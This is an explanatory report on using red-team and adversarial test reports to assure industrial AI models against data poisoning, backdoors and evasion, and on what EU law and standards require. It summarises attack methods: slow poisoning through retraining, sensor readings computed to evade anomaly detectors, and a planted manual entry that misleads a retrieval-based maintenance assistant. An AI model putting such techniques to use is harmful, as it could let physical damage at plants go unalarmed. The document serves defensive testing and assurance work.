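# Red-team and adversarial test reports as assurance against data poisoning and manipulation of industrial AI models

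## Industrial AI models and how they can be manipulated

Industrial AI models are machine-learning systems that factories, power stations, water utilities and other plants use to spot faults, inspect products, predict maintenance needs and advise staff. They learn mostly from records of how the plant has behaved, then use new data to produce an alarm, a forecast or a recommendation. An attacker who can change either the records or the new data can change the model's output. To find out how exposed a model is, a company can have people attack it on purpose and describe the results in a red-team or adversarial test report. Customers and regulators may want to treat the report as assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that others can check. How much confidence it justifies depends on what the testers attacked, what access they had and how hard they tried.

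### Where AI sits in a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers often describe it with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the devices touching the process up to the company's office networks. The table below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, which together represent seven countries.

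| Level | What is there | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Supplies the data that models learn from |
| 1, local controllers | Small computers that run one machine or line | Runs light, pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies on the spot |
| 2, local supervisory | Supervisory systems and control-room screens | Looks for early signs of equipment trouble |
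| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings) and production management | Predicts maintenance needs and recommends actions to staff |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office and corporate IT | Analyses exported plant data and runs language-model tools |

Predictive models mostly work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs) at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners think LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

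### Following the data through a pump-fault detector

Suppose a water utility runs a large pump with sensors for vibration, bearing temperature, motor current, pressure and flow. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a specialised computer near the pump, reads the sensors and commands the motor. It reports to the supervisory system, and the historian records everything it reports. The supplier, the company that provides the AI system, delivers a partly trained anomaly detector, a model that learns normal plant behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. The utility, as operator, finishes the training on its own data: an engineer exports eighteen months of the historian's records, cuts out the periods when the pump was faulty, and trains the detector on the rest.

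*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes a common way for these detectors to decide when to raise an alarm. At each moment, the model predicts every reading, and the software takes the largest gap between a prediction and a measurement. If that gap stays above a threshold for a whole window of consecutive moments, the alarm sounds. The window prevents a single spike from setting off the alarm, and the threshold determines how far readings can stray from the predictions without triggering it.

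Now suppose an attacker wants the pump to wreck itself without an alarm. There are at least eight places to alter data along the way:

1. The sensor and its cable. The attacker can swap the sensor, reprogram it, disturb it from outside or send false values down the line. The controller and the detector then both see the same false reading.
2. The link between the controller and the supervisory system. Here the controller still acts on true readings while the detector and the control room see false ones. Industrial protocols typically have no authentication or encryption, as Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, point out.
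3. The historian. An intruder can rewrite old records without touching the running process.
4. The export and the labels. If somebody deletes a line from the maintenance log, or shifts its dates by a few hours, readings from a failing bearing end up in the pile marked normal.
5. The preprocessing scripts, which align, rescale and discard readings before training.
6. The supplier's partly trained model, and any software library that comes with it.
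7. The data that the engineer uses to set the alarm threshold.
8. The live readings that the finished detector takes in.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list historian exports, archived traces, engineering workstations, alarm logs, staff annotations and automated preprocessing as places where errors or tampering can enter a training set. Several of these can go wrong without an attacker. For example, a careless merge of two exports can do the same damage as a deliberate insertion. Their experiment kept the threshold-setting data clean, which they concede may be optimistic, because whatever corrupted the training data could easily corrupt the threshold-setting data too.

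### Four kinds of manipulation

Here, "manipulation" means anything an attacker might do at those eight points. The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sorts attacks first by whether they happen while the model is learning or once it is in use (NIST, 2025).

Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that it behaves as the attacker wants. In the pump example, the attacker adds hours of data from a failing bearing to the record of normal operation, so the detector learns to classify a hot, shaking bearing as normal.

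Model poisoning means tampering with a pre-trained model or component that someone then builds into the system. The attacker targets what the supplier delivers, so the attack can work even when the utility's own data is clean. NIST links this attack to supply chains and to federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model and send in their updates.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The pump detector might work correctly until the motor current shows a certain faint ripple, and then report normal whatever the bearing's condition. An attacker can plant a backdoor through poisoned data or a poisoned model, but to use it must later be able to put the trigger into the live readings. Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to expose a backdoor because the testers don't know which trigger to try.

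In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the finished model unchanged and alters its inputs so that it gives a wrong output. For instance, the attacker could feed a pump's fault detector a normal vibration signal while the pump is vibrating severely enough to break. Stuxnet, the best-known industrial precedent, predates these detectors. This malicious software changed the rotation speed of nuclear centrifuges and falsified the reported sensor readings to hide the change.

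Evasion and data poisoning are less distinct in a plant than these definitions suggest. A false vibration reading sent today as an attempt at evasion also poisons the training data if the historian stores it and next month's training run includes it.

### A corrupted manual

Attackers can also manipulate language-model assistants without tampering with a sensor. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) studies one such assistant for Fincantieri, the Italian shipbuilder. Failures there are rare, so even experienced staff depend on manuals that list the possible causes and remedies for each symptom. Staff currently search these manuals by hand. The assistant finds the relevant passage and writes an answer from it.

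Someone who can edit the manual can therefore change the advice the assistant gives. The entry for an overheating bearing might tell the technician to stop the pump and check the lubrication. If an attacker changes it to "reset the alarm and continue", the assistant passes this on fluently and confidently. For the attack to work, according to *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the system has to retrieve the false document, and the document has to influence the answer.

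Whether this counts as data poisoning depends on the definition. NIST defines the term, for predictive models, as an attack on training data, and nobody has altered the assistant's training data. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), extends the term to data that a system uses or retrieves while running, which includes the manual. A supplier using NIST's definition could therefore truthfully report a test for data poisoning that did not cover the documents. If the planted text contains commands to the assistant rather than false facts, the draft standard has a separate term for it, indirect prompt injection.

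### What sets industrial models apart

Much of the research on attacking machine learning concerns images, where an attacker can often change pixels freely as long as a person does not notice. An attacker has less freedom with plant data because the readings are physically linked. If a pump moves less water, flow, pressure and motor current all change together, in proportions set by the machinery. Erba and Tippenhauer divide these constraints into consistency between sensors, consistency over time (a heavy bearing cannot cool by forty degrees in a second) and statistical properties such as each sensor's usual average and noise. They compare a replayed sensor signal to old security-camera footage of a public square, which anyone who can see the weather outside can recognize as a recording.

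Correlations between sensors make it considerably harder for attackers to falsify readings undetected. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) found that replaying old normal readings increased the number of alarms unless the attacker controlled about 95% of the signals, because the replayed readings were inconsistent with those from the remaining sensors. Computing false readings that respected the correlations was more effective. In the same paper, changing 4 of 82 sensors this way in data from a water-distribution testbed cut the share of attacks that the detector caught from 0.68 to 0.12.

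The rule that false readings must fit the physics holds only if the detector has learned the physics. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four published detectors with crude false readings, and three of them missed signals that violated the physical laws of the process. In some cases, a constant value reduced detection to zero, though a person looking at the chart would have noticed it. A tester who assumes that only physically plausible attacks matter may therefore skip easier attacks that work.

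The other peculiarity of these models is that they need retraining, because a model of last year's normal operation becomes outdated as pumps wear, seasons change and the plant alters its recipe. In one case that Kravchik and colleagues cite, drift between two recordings from the same testbed made the old detector useless. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes retraining on new data from the monitored system as typical for such detectors, and CISA and its partners recommend updating models continuously with new OT data to reduce false alarms and misses. This is sensible maintenance, but it gives anyone who can influence the plant's readings regular opportunities to change what the model treats as normal.

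Kravchik and colleagues work through how an attacker would use this. The goal in their example is to report a very low level in a water tank that is in fact full, so that it overflows. An untouched detector would object at once. The attacker therefore nudges the reported level a little at a time and lets each retraining absorb the change. The false readings have to meet three conditions together:

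- After retraining on them, the detector accepts the planned attack as normal.
- The false readings raise no alarm themselves, since the plant retrains only on data that raised none.
- Genuine normal readings still raise no alarm, or staff will start asking questions.

These conditions are hard to satisfy at once, and experimental results differ on how often an attacker can do so. Ozbek and colleagues note that many teams build or refresh models offline from curated archives, which prevents slow-drift attacks and leaves the archive as the target.

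### Tests, red-team exercises and audits

An adversarial test is a planned, repeatable measurement of a system under specified attacks. It needs a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, and what they can change. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who know next to nothing and can at most query it, with gray-box attackers in between. For poisoning, the threat model also needs a poison budget, which is the amount of training data the attacker is assumed to control, expressed as a count or a share.

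In their benchmark, Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the training data of eleven detectors in three ways, at budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for 396 contaminated runs. Anyone with the code and the dataset can repeat the test. The 10% figure needs careful wording because it is relative to the clean data, and the added records make up about 9.1% of the final set. None of the attacks was adaptive, meaning designed against the particular defence under test, and the researchers say they did not try for the worst case.

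In a red-team exercise, skilled people try to reach a harmful goal by any route the rules allow. For the pump, the goal might be to make the bearing fail without triggering an alarm, within three weeks and without damaging real equipment. The team may ignore the model and find that a contractor's laptop can edit the maintenance log. Success proves that a route exists, but failure is much harder to interpret because a better team, or the same team with three more weeks, might have found one.

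An auditor compares evidence with stated criteria rather than attacking the model. The auditor checks whether the model that the testers attacked is the one now running, whether the logs support the reported numbers, and whether anybody fixed what the red team found. Above all, the auditor has to judge the test scope, meaning the components, attacks, attacker access and effort that a test covered. CISA and its partners list AI red teaming and audits as separate practices but define neither, and a buyer who asks for one may well receive the other.

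### Reading the numbers

Results of adversarial tests on detectors usually come as two figures. The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that the detector misses. The F1 score balances misses against false alarms. It combines recall, the share of attacks caught (one minus the false-negative rate), with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

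The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If a detector catches 80 of 100 attacks and raises 20 false alarms, precision and recall are both 0.8, so F1 is 0.8 and the false-negative rate is 0.2.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would mislead here because attacks are rare. About 12% of the samples in the data that Ozbek and colleagues used came from attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 88% of the time.

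A detector's false-negative rate and F1 score can each mislead when read alone. Ozbek and colleagues dropped one further detector from their study that had a false-negative rate of only 8%. It raised alarms almost constantly, about nine in ten of them were false, and its F1 was 0.20. In a control room, false alarms cause needless shutdowns and lead staff to ignore the screen. The study's best detector on clean data had an F1 of 0.88 but still missed about a fifth of attack samples.

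The meaning of an error rate also depends on the unit counted. Most of the detectors in that study classified single moments, while one classified windows of thirty consecutive readings. A false-negative rate of 0.2 over moments may mean that the detector detected every attack a little late or that it missed one attack in five entirely, a difference that matters a great deal to a plant.

### Three questions

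A report on the pump detector could include a good F1 score, an honest account of three weeks of red teaming and an auditor's signature, yet cover only the live readings and leave out the historian, the maintenance log and the supplier's model. The first question is therefore what a report should show before anyone relies on it, and the second is who should write it. The supplier knows the model and the operator holds the plant data. An outsider has less reason to favour either company but may see less of the model and the data. An auditor who did not take part in the testing also needs a way to judge whether its scope was wide enough to support the report's claim.

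## What laws and standards ask of the tests

None of the main laws and standards now in force sets a minimum score for an industrial AI model under attack. The EU AI Act is the main binding law that names data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion. It lets the supplier choose the score, and its rules on these attacks do not apply until December 2027. The European standard that would specify the tests is still a draft. As of early December 2026, the remaining documents are voluntary, but a customer can make any of them binding by contract.

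### The duty in the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Suppliers, whom the Act calls providers, must make these systems resilient to outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

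Article 15(5) does not mention testing, so in principle a supplier might comply by restricting access to the historian and screening data before training. Article 9, on risk management, requires suppliers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Under Annex IV, the supplier's technical file has to contain the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

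A signed test report will therefore be compulsory for high-risk systems, but the Act does not expressly require the report to describe an attack. A supplier may try to show that a detector resists poisoning without ever trying to poison one, though this would be hard. Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable language models.

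Article 15(5) of the Act refers to "unauthorised third parties", which also leaves some doubt about whether it covers insiders. The engineer who exports the historian's records has permission to do so and is not obviously a third party. A supplier who reads the phrase narrowly could leave a disgruntled employee out of the threat model, even though that employee can reach the export, the labels and the preprocessing scripts without breaking into anything.

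### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

An industrial system can become high-risk through the Act's list of sensitive uses or through product-safety law. The critical infrastructure entry in that list, Annex III, covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The product-safety route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on lifts, but only if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product.

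Most of the difficulty lies in the term "safety component". The following are plausible readings of the Act and its recitals (the explanatory notes at its start), and no court has confirmed them:

- A water utility's detector that shuts down a pump before it bursts is probably high-risk. The recitals give the monitoring of water pressure as an example.
- A detector that only tells the maintenance team when to replace a bearing probably is not, because it protects the pump indirectly.
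- A detector that looks only for cyberattacks is not, because the recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. This exclusion would cover many of the detectors in the research literature, including the ones that Kravchik and colleagues poisoned.
- A camera that rejects dented tins in a food factory is not. Food production is missing from the infrastructure entry, and the camera protects nobody from injury.

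The exclusion for cybersecurity tools has an odd result, since an attacker may poison such a tool to wreck the pump. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, and the final version may settle some of these cases.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the supporting standards were late, but the new dates are fixed, so the duties could start before the standards are ready.

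A system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include a city-owned water utility, must comply by a separate deadline even without a redesign. The exemption for older systems could matter a great deal in plants, where equipment stays in service for decades. Monthly retraining on new readings arguably does not change the design. If regulators agree, a detector installed in 2027 could keep learning from new data for years without Article 15(5) applying to it.

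The rules for factory machines need to be checked separately, because the Omnibus also amended the Machinery Regulation. According to Mondaq, the Act applies in full to products under only some of the product laws in Annex I, while the other laws add AI requirements through their own rules.

### The draft European standard

The Act's articles are short, and the EU relies on standards to fill in the detail. A supplier who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, has a presumption of conformity. Regulators assume that the system meets the matching legal requirement unless somebody shows otherwise.

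For Article 15(5), the intended standard is prEN 18282, in which "pr" marks a draft. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote it at the Commission's request. Clause 10 deals with protective measures and arranges them under the Act's own verbs, from "prevent" to "control". Clause 11 deals with verification and testing. Its headings in the contents list are:

- general requirements
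- life cycle triggers
- types of cybersecurity testing
- poisoning resistance testing
- adversarial testing, with parts on identifying relevant attacks, on test design and execution, and on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge
- confidentiality testing
- model or algorithm exploitation testing
- composite and red-team testing
- acceptance criteria

CEN-CENELEC's free sample contains only the contents list, the introduction and the opening definitions. Its German member, DIN, sells the full text from 149.80 euros. The headings are promising for anyone worried about poisoning, because they separate it from evasion and include the attacker's knowledge. The heading "Life cycle triggers" presumably refers to the events after which a supplier has to test again. If retraining is such an event, a detector that retrains every month could need twelve tests a year instead of one.

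The page numbers in the contents list show that protective measures take up about twelve pages and testing fewer than four. The passage on poisoning resistance testing is confined to page 37, which it shares with three other headings, and "Acceptance criteria" fits within page 39 alongside parts of several other passages. That space could hold a rule for choosing thresholds, or a number or two, but hardly a set of pass marks for different kinds of plant. According to the scope, however, the document does provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, so "Acceptance criteria" is the first passage for buyers of the full text to check.

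The draft's introduction states that AI-specific cybersecurity risks "cannot be fully eliminated", and the draft offers no guarantee against every possible attack. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the supplier may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility seems sensible while methods are still immature, but it also means that two suppliers could both claim to follow the standard after doing quite different things.

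The draft does not cover conventional IT security. On most readings, a contractor's laptop that can edit the maintenance log is a conventional weakness, even though it makes it easy to poison the training data. A supplier who tested only what the draft covers could miss it, unless the passage on "composite" testing covers conventional weaknesses and data poisoning together.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example could also narrow the tests, because it requires a *small* perturbation compared with a typical input. That suits images, but Erba and Tippenhauer fooled some plant detectors with a constant value, which can be far from normal readings. A tester working from this definition might never try that attack, although the draft's broader definition of model evasion would cover it.

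On 7 May 2026 the draft went out for public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The enquiry closed on 14 July at CEN-CENELEC's Lithuanian member body and on 15 July at DIN. The result does not appear to be public. In October 2026 European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date, reported that one harmonised AI standard had been published and all the others were still under development.

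The published standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. Article 17 concerns how a supplier organises its work, so a certificate for EN 18286 is not evidence that anyone tested a model against poisoning, and buyers should not accept it as such.

A June catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Digital Policy Alert records that EN 18286 had been published by 30 July 2026 and became a harmonised standard on 14 October, so harmonisation took at least eleven weeks. If prEN 18282 were published on schedule and harmonised as quickly, suppliers would have a harmonised text around the end of March 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk duties apply.

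The January date looks optimistic. The Commission first asked for the AI standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed both deadlines. However, a summary on Longterm Wiki describes an exceptional measure of October 2025 that lets a draft go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, which would save some months. Outsiders can follow little of this process. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission.

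### Documents that suppliers can use now

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), EN 304 223, is a finished European standard from the telecommunications standards body ETSI. Its sixteen pages set out thirteen security principles, covering everything from design to the disposal of old models and data. Principle 9 is "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to a UK government code of practice, which gives an idea of what the principle involves. Under the code, developers have to test whatever they release as part of a security assessment, and operators have to test again before deployment, with the developers' help. Anyone who adopts the standard has a duty to test, but that duty is very general.

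EN 304 223 also fits industrial plants imperfectly. Its scope refers to systems that incorporate deep neural networks, such as generative AI, so it is unclear whether a simpler statistical detector counts. It defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into a training set. An attacker who deletes a line from the maintenance log introduces only genuine readings, so under a literal reading this might not count as data poisoning. In January 2026, techUK wrote that ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, a companion specification for checking conformity.

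Industrial suppliers are more likely to know IEC 62443-4-1 (2018), the international standard for developing secure products for industrial control systems. Its testing practice requires suppliers to:

- check that the product meets its security requirements
- test whether each protection against a threat in the threat model works, including by trying to defeat it
- look for vulnerabilities, for example by feeding the product malformed inputs and scanning for known flaws
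- carry out penetration tests, in which testers try to find and exploit weaknesses

The standard also has rules on how independent the testers should be. Its requirement to test protections could cover poisoning as worded, although it was not written for machine learning. If the supplier's threat model includes "attacker edits historian records before training", the supplier has to test whatever is supposed to stop that. Without that entry, a supplier can follow the testing practice fully without doing any tests that involve the training data.

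Timing is a bigger problem. IEC 62443-4-1 covers the supplier's development process, but the pump detector finishes its training at the water utility. So even thorough tests by the supplier can come before the training run that an attacker would corrupt.

An international specification for red-team exercises is in development but not close to publication. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), numbered TS 42119-7, would give guidance on planning and running red teaming of any type of AI system, and on documenting and reporting the findings. The project entered the work programme on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00 (newly registered). In late August 2026 DIN, the German member of CEN-CENELEC, still listed it as an approved work item. Until the specification is published, "we conducted an AI red-team exercise" has no agreed international meaning, so a buyer has to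 ask what the team did.

NIST AI 100-2 is the taxonomy behind the standard attack vocabulary. NIST intends it as a common language for other standards and practice guides, and ETSI lists the 2023 edition among its references. A tester can use it to write a precise threat model or to notice a missing class of attack, but it has no pass or fail criteria.

### Advice written for plants

The December 2025 joint guidance from CISA and its partners is the closest of these documents to daily work in a plant. It is explicitly voluntary and recommends testing in stages. Operators should start on infrastructure built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick repeats, then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware but run no live process. The AI system should go into production for further tests only after sufficient testing on those systems. Operators can also ask vendors about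 their own testing or request proof of regular security audits.

This order makes sense for poisoning tests too, because nobody should train a live detector on false data to test it. But the guidance's testing section never mentions poisoning. It concentrates on safe and reliable operation, and a plant could follow all of it without testing the effect of altered training data. It also advises against exposing production data in test environments, but a realistic poisoning test needs the plant's own historian data or something very like it. A plant would have to protect its test environment about as well as the historian, or accept a less realistic test on substitute data.

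CISA and its partners mention data poisoning in their section on monitoring, where they advise plants to update their threat models regularly with AI-specific attacks. The section lists AI red teaming alongside dashboards, logs and network controls in an example about a predictive maintenance system. The agencies want regular red teaming that tests resilience, but they specify no method, duration or minimum scope. They treat red teaming as a recurring check during operation, which suits a model that keeps changing better than a single test before launch would.

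The agencies recommend three ETSI documents, including an earlier version of EN 304 223, but in the same section they acknowledge a weakness, describing current international AI standards as broadly aligned with office-type IT environments. EN 304 223 itself came out in the same month as the guidance and did little to change this. Plants in the EU may eventually get practical help from the European Commission's July 2026 *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. It includes a secure testing platform for organisations in critical sectors such as energy, but does not require plants to test.

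### The missing numbers

| Document | Standing in December 2026 | Who decides what counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | The supplier, before testing |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Unsettled; the draft has a short passage on acceptance criteria |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Whoever tests, guided by the word "appropriate" |
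| IEC 62443-4-1 | Published, voluntary | The supplier, starting from its own threat model |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Registered project | Nobody yet; the planned scope mentions no pass mark |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Published reference work | Nobody, since it contains no test to pass |
| Joint guidance | Voluntary advice | The plant |

A pass mark such as "F1 of at least 0.7 under poisoning" means little unless someone also fixes the poison budget, the attacker's knowledge, the testers' effort and the number of repeats. The smallest and largest budgets in Ozbek and colleagues' benchmark are 1% and 10%. On the pump's eighteen months of records, these would mean about five and a half days and nearly eight weeks of false readings. A supplier who tests at 1% with random noise may publish a better score than a competitor who tests at 10% with attacks designed against its own defences, and nothing in the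 published documents would make the two reports comparable.

There are decent reasons not to fix pass thresholds in laws and standards. A missed fault matters more at a dam than on a biscuit production line, attack methods change faster than standards do, and suppliers might tune their models to pass one fixed test. But this leaves suppliers largely setting their own tests. Article 9 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring suppliers to define the thresholds before testing, so readers of the report can at least check whether that happened.

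## The case for attempted attacks as the main evidence

Since the published rules leave suppliers largely free to choose their own tests, a buyer has to decide which evidence to trust most. Some security specialists would put attempted attacks first, because a control is unproven until someone has tried to defeat it. For example, a water utility may have a policy that only two engineers can edit the historian. A reviewer can confirm that the policy exists and that the right people signed it, but testing whether it works requires trying to edit the historian from a third account.

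DNV's *AI ‘red-teaming’ for critical infrastructure industries* makes this argument for energy, shipping and manufacturing. DNV says formal assessments and reviews of training data "may not uncover all potential threats, especially those that arise from complex interactions" within a system. DNV sells red-teaming services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though it also recommends combining red-teaming with those assessments and reviews. In *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, an Idaho National Laboratory report on AI in nuclear plants, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) similarly want plants to evaluate their security controls against known attacks on models.

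The case for relying on attempted attacks is stronger for machine learning than for most software. An engineer can read a firewall's rules and work out what it blocks, but nobody can tell from a trained network's weights how 3% of false data would have changed them. The practical way to find out is to add the false data, retrain the network and check the results. If an attack makes the pump detector accept a failing bearing as normal even once, that also disproves any claim in its documentation that it cannot be fooled in this way. People disagree about whether a failed attack is evidence that a model would resist stronger attackers.

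### How to run a poisoning test

For the pump detector, a poisoning test would go roughly like this:

1. Fix the attacker's goal and access. For example, the attacker wants the detector to stay silent while a bearing overheats, and can add records to the historian export but cannot touch the preprocessing scripts or the data that sets the alarm threshold.
2. Copy the training pipeline onto isolated machines, including the preprocessing, the threshold-setting and any screening of suspicious records. Testers who leave out the screening will probably overstate the danger.
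3. Train several clean models with different random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the records. The spread among the clean models shows how much results vary when nobody is attacking.
4. Insert the altered records at several budgets, say 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%. A single budget cannot show where the damage starts.
5. Retrain from the same starting point at each budget, with the same seeds, and set the threshold again if the plant would.
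6. Try every model on ordinary data with the usual faults and, separately, on the overheating bearing. Then compare the results with those of the clean models.

Four budgets and five seeds require training twenty poisoned models and five clean ones for each kind of attack. This takes little compute for a small detector that trains in minutes, but could take a lot for a large vision model.

The two sets of results in step 6 measure different things. A competent attacker wants the model to perform normally on everything except the target, so a model can score well on ordinary data even when the attack has fully succeeded. Testing for a backdoor requires a further comparison with the trigger present. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, the documentation of a software tool for such tests, describes one procedure for image models. The tool puts a trigger on objects of one class in a chosen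 fraction of the training images and changes those objects' labels to another class. After training, it adds the trigger to test images to see whether the model gives the false label. Testing the clean models with the trigger is also useful, because a bright patch may confuse even an unpoisoned model.

### How an evasion test differs

An evasion test requires no retraining, so testers can attack the exact model the supplier delivered and try many attacks quickly. Most of the difficulty is in producing false inputs that a real attacker could send.

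Erba and colleagues worked through this for detectors in water systems. Their main target was a neural network trained only on normal operation, which tries to reproduce each set of readings it receives. With n sensors, readings sᵢ and reproduced values oᵢ, the detector calculates

error = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²

The alarm sounds when this error, averaged over a short window, exceeds a threshold. The detector's designers set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of errors on the training data. The attacker starts with readings from a plant in trouble and tries to bring the error back below the threshold by changing only the readings from sensors they control.

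The false readings have to be consistent with the true ones that the attacker cannot change, because the network uses the other readings to reproduce each one. It will probably reproduce an inconsistent set badly, which increases the error. Some constraints are strict, such as a pump's status being only on or off, and a pump that is off having to report a speed of zero.

The researchers used a simulated water network with 43 sensors and a physical testbed in Singapore, from which they used 82. They compared three ways of hiding an attack:

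- Replay, in which the attacker sends old normal readings.
- An informed search, in which the attacker knows the detector's internals and repeatedly adjusts the sensor with the largest error.
- A learned disguise, in which the attacker knows only that some such detector exists, eavesdrops on normal traffic and trains a separate network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

The table gives the detector's recall, here the share of moments under attack that it caught.

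| What the attacker controls and does | Simulated network | Physical testbed |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors, replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, informed search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, learned disguise | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One controller's sensors, replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One controller's sensors, informed search | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One controller's sensors, learned disguise | 0.34 | 0.36 |
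| The same, but unable to read other sensors | 0.39 | 0.45 |

A supplier could make the testbed detector look useless or nearly unaffected by reporting only one of these rows. The replay results are the most surprising, because security researchers commonly assumed that replay was very strong. It was very strong when the attacker had all the sensors, but in the testbed it achieved almost nothing with only one controller's sensors. In the simulated network, the same limited replay worked about as well as the more sophisticated attacks. The paper's general finding that replay needs about 95% of the sensors therefore seems to depend on which sensors the attacker holds.

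Two further details of the design are worth copying. First, the attacker who used the learned disguise could not test guesses on the detector, because in a real plant a bad guess might set off the alarm. A test that allows thousands of guesses without that risk is realistic only for an attacker who has a copy of the model. Second, the false readings had to be ready before the next true ones were due. On the testbed data, where readings arrived every second, the learned disguise took about 5 milliseconds and the informed search 0.6 seconds on average.

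Finally, the researchers ran a detector live in the testbed and caused five real disturbances, lasting between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them when the readings were not disguised, and none when the researchers used either the informed search or the learned disguise. Five disturbances is a small sample, and the researchers assumed that the attacker controlled every sensor and simulated the falsification of the readings. The trial showed that the calculations are fast enough for a live plant, but it did not test whether an intruder could gain the access needed to use them.

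### What a red-team exercise adds

Both kinds of test assume the attacker has some access, and a red team can check whether that assumption is reasonable. For the pump detector, the team would try to reach the historian from the office network, or to change a label in the maintenance log without leaving a record. It might also send the supplier's engineers a convincing email and see who opens the attachment.

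Attempted attacks can also replace guesswork about the poison budget, the share of training data an attacker can alter. If the red team can alter only the latest month of an eighteen-month record, an attacker with the same access controls at most about 5.6% of the data, so a test that poisons 10% would be more than severe enough. If the team gets administrator rights on the labelling tool, an attacker could change any share of the labels, and 10% may be too mild.

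Sometimes the team will find that the attacker has a better option than poisoning. Someone who can already send commands to the pump's controller has little reason to spend months corrupting a model, unless they also want to keep the alarm quiet. This finding helps in deciding what to fix first, and the team cannot get it from a test confined to the model.

### Steel, ships and reactors

The most recent of three industrial cases is *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), by researchers in Norway and Finland. They trained a popular object detection model on images from a steel plant, then poisoned either the images or the labels. The simulated attacker aimed to make the model misjudge how critical a defect was, misjudge its size, or miss it. Poisoned labels could cause serious errors in size and criticality with less than 12% of the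 training data compromised. Poisoned images had little effect, even when more than half of the samples in a class were altered.

Given this result, a steelmaker with a limited budget should probably protect the labelling tool before the image store. However, the two percentages have different bases. If a dataset had six classes of equal size, half of one class would be about 8% of the whole, so the image attacks were not necessarily larger than the label attacks. The finding also covers only the image attacks that the researchers tried, and others might work better.

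The other two cases are older and mainly of historical interest as evidence about particular models, but their methods are still instructive. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) proposed a procedure of agreeing the scope, gathering information, attacking, reporting and retesting. They tried it on an uncrewed boat of the University of Plymouth and the Royal Navy. When the boat loses contact with its operators, a vision model watches for obstacles. The boat stops and waits if the model detects an object, and otherwise continues.

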